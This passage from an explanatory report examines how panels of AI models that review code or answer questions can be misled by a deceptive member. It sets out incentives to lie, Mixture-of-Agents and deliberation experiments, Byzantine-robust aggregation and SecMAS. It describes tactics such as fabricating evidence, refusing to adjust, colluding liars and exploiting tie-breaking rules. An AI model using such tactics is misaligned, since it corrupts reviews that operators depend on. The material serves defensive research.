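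Even a member that cares only about money may have a reason to lie if the decision determines which outcomes anyone sees. Suppose the operator learns whether a change had a flaw only if the panel approves it. The operator pays each member 1 minus its Brier score on approved changes and nothing on blocked ones. The fifth member of profile A believes there is a 0.60 chance of a flaw. If it reports 0.60, the panel blocks the change and the member earns nothing. If it reports 0.09, the average falls just below 0.5, the change goes through, and the member expects to earn 0.50. If the operator instead charged members their Brier score on approved changes, they would have an incentive to get changes blocked.

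Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm studied this problem in 2010 for decision markets, in which traders predict how well each possible action would work and the organiser takes the action with the best forecast. They proved that a trader can always profit by exaggerating how well an inferior action would work. Only the prediction about the chosen action can be checked against an outcome, so a trader may prefer the action on which it can earn the most.

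Yiling Chen and colleagues showed in 2011 how to restore the incentive to report honestly. The organiser must give every action some chance of being chosen, and divide each score by the probability it gave to the action it took. It must therefore sometimes take an action it believes to be worse.

A code panel can get the same effect more safely with audits. If it thoroughly inspects a random 5 percent of blocked changes and multiplies the payments on those by 20, a member's expected payment for a given report is the same whether the panel blocks the change or approves it. Audits also help with track records, because without them a false alarm that blocks a change never counts against the member that raised it.

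## Letting members talk before they are counted

None of the rules so far lets the fifth member of profile B explain its judgment. If it could show the other four which line of code is wrong, they would probably change their judgments, and the panel would block the change under any rule. But the deceptive member of profile A would get the same chance to talk the others out of a correct judgment.

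The limits on influence in the earlier sections assume that the other members' reports stay fixed. One member of five can move an average by at most 0.20 because it controls one report in five. If the others read its report and adjust theirs, it partly controls those too.

Suppose the members of profile A see one another's reports. Each honest member then moves its report halfway towards the average of all five, while the liar keeps reporting 0.01.

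| | Honest reports | Average | Median | Votes for "flaw" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any exchange | 0.55 to 0.65 | 0.482 | 0.600 | 4 of 5 |
| After one exchange | 0.52 to 0.57 | 0.435 | 0.541 | 4 of 5 |
| After two exchanges | 0.48 to 0.50 | 0.392 | 0.488 | 1 of 5 |

When members report independently, the median and the majority vote both reject the change despite the lie. After two exchanges, both approve it, although the liar has offered no argument. If the exchanges continued, every honest report would move towards the liar's 0.01, because only the liar never adjusts. Real models don't follow such a simple formula, but if they tend to adjust towards the group at all, a member that never adjusts has disproportionate influence.

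Some panels give all the members' written answers to another model, which writes the final answer. One member's influence then has no fixed limit, because the merging model may ignore a bad answer or adopt it completely, depending on how convincing it is.

### Mixture-of-Agents with one deceptive member

Mixture-of-Agents, a widely used design of this kind, arranges models in layers. Models in the first layer answer the question independently. Each model in the next layer reads all of these answers and writes a new one, and a single model, the aggregator, turns the last set into the final answer. In *This Is Your Doge, If It Please You*, Wolf, Yoon and Bogunovic (2025) tested what happens when one of seven models in this design is deceptive, using two layers of three models and an aggregator.

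The first test was AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of 805 open-ended questions. A judge model compares each answer with one from an older version of GPT-4, and the score is the share of comparisons won, adjusted for length. Llama 3.1 70B scored 38.1 percent alone and 49.2 percent as the aggregator of an honest team. When one model in the second layer, Llama 3.1 405B, argued for misleading conclusions, the score fell to 37.9 percent, so the other six models no longer gave any benefit. The drop was 11 points, compared with 7 when the deceptive model in the same position had 8 billion parameters.

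The second test used 500 hard multiple-choice questions about long passages. The aggregator couldn't see the passage and relied on the other models' explanations. Honest models knew the correct answer and argued for it without stating it. The deceptive model argued for a wrong answer and against the right one, and could invent evidence. In the worst case, the aggregator was Mixtral 8x22B and each of the other models saw only part of the passage. Mixtral answered 37.9 percent of the questions correctly without help, 92.8 percent with six honest models and 44.3 percent when one of the six was deceptive.

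Only one of the three explanations that Mixtral read in that case came from the liar. If the three models in the second layer had voted, the two honest ones would have won, since they already knew the answer. That makes the test artificial, but it also shows how much more influence a lie can have when a model merges the explanations than when the models vote.

The damage was smaller when every model could read the whole passage. In the next table, the single liar is in the second layer. Where there are three liars, two are in the first layer and one is in the second. All figures are percentages of questions answered correctly.

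| Aggregator | All honest | One liar | Three liars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 98.2 | 71.8 | 23.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 97.4 | 87.8 | 39.2 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 99.0 | 91.8 | 43.0 |

A deceptive model did less harm here when the aggregator was larger, although increasing the aggregator from 70 to 405 billion parameters made little difference. On AlpacaEval, the harm was about the same whatever the aggregator's size.

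The liars' position also mattered. With the 70B aggregator, accuracy was 64.2 percent with three liars in the second layer, but 23.2 percent with three in the first. When the liars were in the first layer, the aggregator read only what honest models had written. Those models had the passage and the correct answer, but after reading three false explanations they wrote ones that misled the aggregator. Liars in the second layer did less harm because they had read honest explanations, which weakened their deception. When Wolf and colleagues made the liars ignore what they had read, those closer to the aggregator did more damage.

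They also tried four defences, none of which requires knowing which member is lying. Two of them have the aggregator answer separately from every subset of the three explanations. The panel then either takes a majority vote on these answers or sorts them into two groups by meaning and discards the smaller one. The other two sort the explanations themselves into two groups. The panel then either discards the smaller group or tells the aggregator which group each explanation is in.

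| | Reading test (%) | AlpacaEval (%) |
|---|---|---|
| All honest | 92.8 | 49.2 |
| One liar, no defence | 44.3 | 37.9 |
| Subsets, then a vote | 61 | not applicable |
| Subsets, discard the smaller group | 80 | 50.1 |
| Explanations, discard the smaller group | 82 | 50.2 |
| Explanations, tell the aggregator | 55 | not applicable |

The vote probably recovered so little because four of the seven subsets contain the liar's explanation. If the aggregator believed that explanation every time it appeared, the liar would win four votes to three. Discarding the smaller group worked better, but this method drops one of the three explanations even when every model is honest, and if two models told similar lies, it would drop the true explanation.

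These experiments used only models from 2024, more than two years older than the strongest models of late 2026. Newer aggregators may be harder to fool, but they would also face newer deceptive models that are more persuasive.

### What honest members gain from talking

Discussion among honest models can beat averaging. In *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds*, Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas (2026) used three small models from different companies (Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 nano and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite). Each model answered privately, then joined a chat of up to ten rounds in which the three tried to agree. The four tasks were counting disks in a photographed jar, rating 100 research papers, spotting sabotage by an AI agent, and forecasting 44 results at the 2026 football World Cup.

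On every task, the agreed answers were more accurate than the average of the same members' first answers. On the jars, the squared error, measured on a logarithmic scale, fell from 0.195 to 0.164. It fell less when the models saw one another's numbers but couldn't talk, so the arguments accounted for part of the improvement.

The sabotage task comes closest to code review. Discussion improved the panel's ratings in 19 of the 25 cases that contained sabotage, and there were no alarms in the 25 harmless cases. When the models rated the sabotage cases again in private, 417 of 447 ratings exactly matched the value their group had agreed on, so a vote at that point would in effect count one opinion three times. The agent under review was sometimes malicious, but the three models judging it were always honest.

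*The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds* (Schneider and Schramm, 2025) tested larger models (GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) on 202 yes-or-no questions from a forecasting tournament. Each model made a forecast, read the other two models' forecasts and reasons, and revised its own once. The log loss of the panel's median forecast, which is the logarithmic score with the sign reversed, fell from 0.501 to 0.481, an improvement of about 4 percent. If discussion had no effect, an improvement this large would arise by chance about 1.7 percent of the time. But this was the only clear result among four comparisons, so the evidence is modest. Log loss fell by a similar amount when each model had different background information, but those results varied more and chance could explain the fall.

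Neither study found that discussion helped when the three members were copies of one model. In the forecasting study, copies did slightly worse after discussion, but the difference could be due to chance. Different models have more information to exchange, but adding a model from another company may mean adding one the operator has less reason to trust.

Asking only the best model would sometimes have worked better still. In three of the four tasks that Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues tried, one model's own answers beat the group's agreed answers. That model was Gemini for the jars and the football, and Claude for the research papers, so the operator would have had to know which model to pick for each task.

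### Voting or talking until everyone agrees

A discussion can end with a vote or continue until enough members accept the same answer. *Voting or Consensus?* (Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues, 2025) compared four kinds of voting with three kinds of consensus, which required agreement from more than half, more than two thirds or all of the members. The members were three copies of Llama 3 8B, each playing a different expert.

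On average, voting scored 13.2 points higher than consensus on three reasoning tests, and consensus scored 2.8 points higher on three knowledge tests. Voting's lead on the reasoning tests varied widely, from 26.4 points on murder mysteries and 13.1 on reading comprehension to only 0.2 on the third test. Voting panels also talked for longer, 3.4 rounds on average against 1.4, so the panels differed in more than how they decided. One form of voting, which let members approve as many answers as they liked, failed to produce a decision in 59 percent of cases because members tended to approve everything.

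*L-MAD* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the better choice also depends on the model. The comparison used 264 questions about whether Japanese statutes supported particular legal claims. Each panel again consisted of copies of one model with different roles. The table gives average accuracy in percent, and its second column shows the best result for one model working without discussion.

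| Model | Without discussion | Consensus | Voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.5 | 88.5 | 84.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 90.0 | 88.6 | 85.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 83.0 | 87.2 | 89.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 73.1 | 64.5 | 68.5 |

Consensus did better than voting with the two larger models, and voting did better with the two smaller ones. Nguyen and colleagues say this is because small models readily adopt the first or dominant argument, even a flawed one. For two of the four models, discussion of either kind gave worse results than no discussion.

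Both studies found that adding members helped slightly and adding rounds hurt. Kaesberg and colleagues also raised scores by up to 3.3 points by having every member draft an answer before reading anyone else's. Kaesberg's earlier thesis, *Decision Protocols in Multi-Agent Large Language Model Conversations* (2024), instead had a single judge choose the final answer. This worked well on logic problems, but a deceptive judge would have total control over that answer.

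These studies used models from 2024 and 2025, most of them small, and none included a deceptive member. Deciding by consensus seems especially risky with a deceptive member, because it can refuse to compromise and wait for the others to give way. The council experiments in *Counting Moves, Weighing Voices* did include adversaries, and counting only the first-round votes worked better under attack.

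### Keeping a record from before the discussion

A panel can limit a deceptive member's influence by collecting every member's report before any of them reads another's. If the members report again after discussion, the operator has two sets of reports. If it counts the first set, the limits on influence described earlier apply, but the panel loses whatever the discussion added.

The operator can also compare the two sets and send a case to a person when they lead to different decisions. In the worked example, the vote in profile A changes from 4–1 for "flaw" to 4–1 against, without any new evidence. In profile B, the vote might reverse because the fifth member has pointed out the faulty line. The size of the shift doesn't distinguish these cases, but a person or an automated test can check the line.

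DecentLLMs, the system in *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (Jo, 2025), avoids discussion by separating the models that answer (workers) from those that judge (evaluators). Workers answer without seeing one another's answers. Evaluators then score every answer on five criteria, and the system combines each answer's scores with the geometric median and returns the answer that scores best. It assumes that most workers and most evaluators are honest.

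### Ignoring the most extreme neighbours

Other systems let members revise their answers but limit how much they can influence one another. Engineers call a component "Byzantine" if it may fail in any way, including by sending different reports to different members. In a classic method for combining numbers, each member allows for up to F Byzantine neighbours. At every step, it ignores up to F of the highest reports above its own number and up to F of the lowest below it, then averages the rest with its own. This resembles a trimmed mean, except that each member does its own trimming.

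With F = 1 in profile A, every honest member discards the 0.01, and after one exchange their reports lie between 0.58 and 0.60. In profile B, the cautious members discard the 0.98, and the fifth member moves down to 0.58. Like trimming, the method protects the group from a lone liar, but it also makes the group ignore a member who is alone in discovering something.

*Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026) adapts this idea to written answers. Each member scores its neighbours' answers and its own. It discards the answers that score below its own, up to the F lowest, and uses the rest to revise its answer. A liar can't raise its standing by claiming to be certain, because members ignore the confidence others claim.

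Members need enough links between them, though they don't all have to hear one another. For any two groups with no members in common, at least one group must contain a member that hears from F + 1 or more members outside its group. That member may discard F answers, so at least one outside answer remains. Two groups of three joined by a single link fail this condition even for F = 1, because the two linked members could each discard the other's answer, and the groups might then settle on different answers. If seven members all hear one another, the smaller of any two groups has at most three members, each of which hears at least four outsiders, so the condition holds for any F up to 3.

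Lee and colleagues prove two guarantees that hold when no member has more than F unreliable neighbours. First, a reliable member keeps only answers that it scores at least as high as its lowest-scored answer from a reliable member. The scores don't measure truth, so a lie that the listener finds convincing stays in. Second, information can still travel from at least one member to all the others, although that member isn't guaranteed to be honest.

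In the test with the newest model, four honest copies of GPT-5.6 Sol and three adversaries worked on problems from a 2025 mathematics competition. The honest copies initially solved every problem. After six rounds of discussion, they were right on only 10 percent of the problems under an older method that relies on stated confidence, and on 93 percent under the new method. But a majority vote before the discussion would have been right every time, by four votes to three.

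Discussion helped more when some honest members were weak. In one test, four stronger and two weaker Qwen models faced one adversary on 500 mathematics problems. Over six rounds, the weaker models' accuracy rose from 43 to 60 percent and the stronger ones' from 68 to 71. Six rounds among seven members require 91 model calls, compared with seven for a plain vote. The adversaries in all these tests were crude. They repeated stored answers from a weak model, claimed complete confidence, and didn't tailor their lies to the listener.

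### Choosing one text instead of merging them

In *Securing Multi-Agent Systems by Design*, Wang, Chen and Gong (2026) tested more capable attackers. A manager model split each task into parts and sent each part to a group of ten members. Two malicious members of one group worked together and practised on a copy of the system to find the most effective misleading answers. The 500 tasks covered education, finance, healthcare, law and news, and the models included GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.8. The strongest of these models was a generation behind the best models at the end of 2026.

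When the manager summarised the ten answers, the attackers caused a wrong final answer in 61 percent of the news tasks. They did this without knowing the other members' answers, the merging rule or the model that applied it. When a detector removed suspicious answers before the summary, the attack still succeeded in 44 to 51 percent of tasks, depending on the field.

DecentLLMs did no better, failing in 47 to 54 percent of tasks, and in 90 to 94 percent when the attackers knew everything about the system. Its geometric median protects against a minority of dishonest evaluators, but here the evaluators were honest and all read the same misleading text, which could shift their scores in the same direction.

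Wang and colleagues propose SecMAS, a rule that returns the single answer most similar to the others. Software turns each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measures the similarity of every pair. With m members and at most f liars, an answer's score is the sum of its similarities to its m − f − 2 closest neighbours. With ten members and two liars, that is six neighbours. Two liars can write nearly identical answers, but to score well, each answer must also resemble five honest ones.

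This attack succeeded in at most about 2 percent of tasks under SecMAS, even when the attackers knew the rule and adapted to it. SecMAS doesn't use a model to read and merge the answers, so persuasive wording cannot sway the merging step. Without an attack, its final answers were about as close to the correct ones as those produced under the other rules.

The experiments support the rule better than its formal guarantee does. The proof assumes that honest answers are probably close to the correct one. If every honest answer has a similarity of at least 1 − ε to it, the chosen answer's similarity is at least 1 − C²ε, where

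C = 1 + 2√((m − f − 2) / (m − 2f − 1)).

For ten members and two liars, C² is about 10.2. If the honest answers have a similarity of 0.95, the guaranteed minimum for the chosen answer is only 0.49. If they have a similarity of 0.80, the minimum falls below −1, the lowest possible similarity, so it guarantees nothing. In the tests without an attack, the final answers had an average similarity of about 0.78 to the correct ones.

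Similarity between explanations is also a poor guide to whether a member's reasons are honest. Xu and Ounis (2026), in *Certifiable Semantic Agreement Among LLM Agents*, studied attackers that gave the same verdict as most honest members but falsified the reasoning. Honest members explained the same verdict so differently that their texts were often further from one another than the false texts were from the centre of the honest texts. A filter loose enough to accept most honest explanations therefore let in 90 percent of the more evasive attacks. Counting shared words worked better than comparing embeddings, but it still missed many attacks.

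Xu and Ounis also found that two liars could exploit the tie-breaking rule in their system. Suppose eight honest members judge a scientific claim, and five find the evidence insufficient while three find that it supports the claim. Two liars then vote for "supports", which ties the vote at five each. If the published rule settles ties in favour of "supports", the liars win without writing anything unusual. Xu and Ounis fixed this by refusing to certify a tied result.

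A stricter answer format made honest answers about twenty times less spread out without bringing those with falsified reasoning any closer, so a filter could separate them. The code panel could similarly ask each member for a verdict, a line number and the type of flaw instead of a free explanation. These reports are easier to compare, and the panel can count them without another model reading and merging them.
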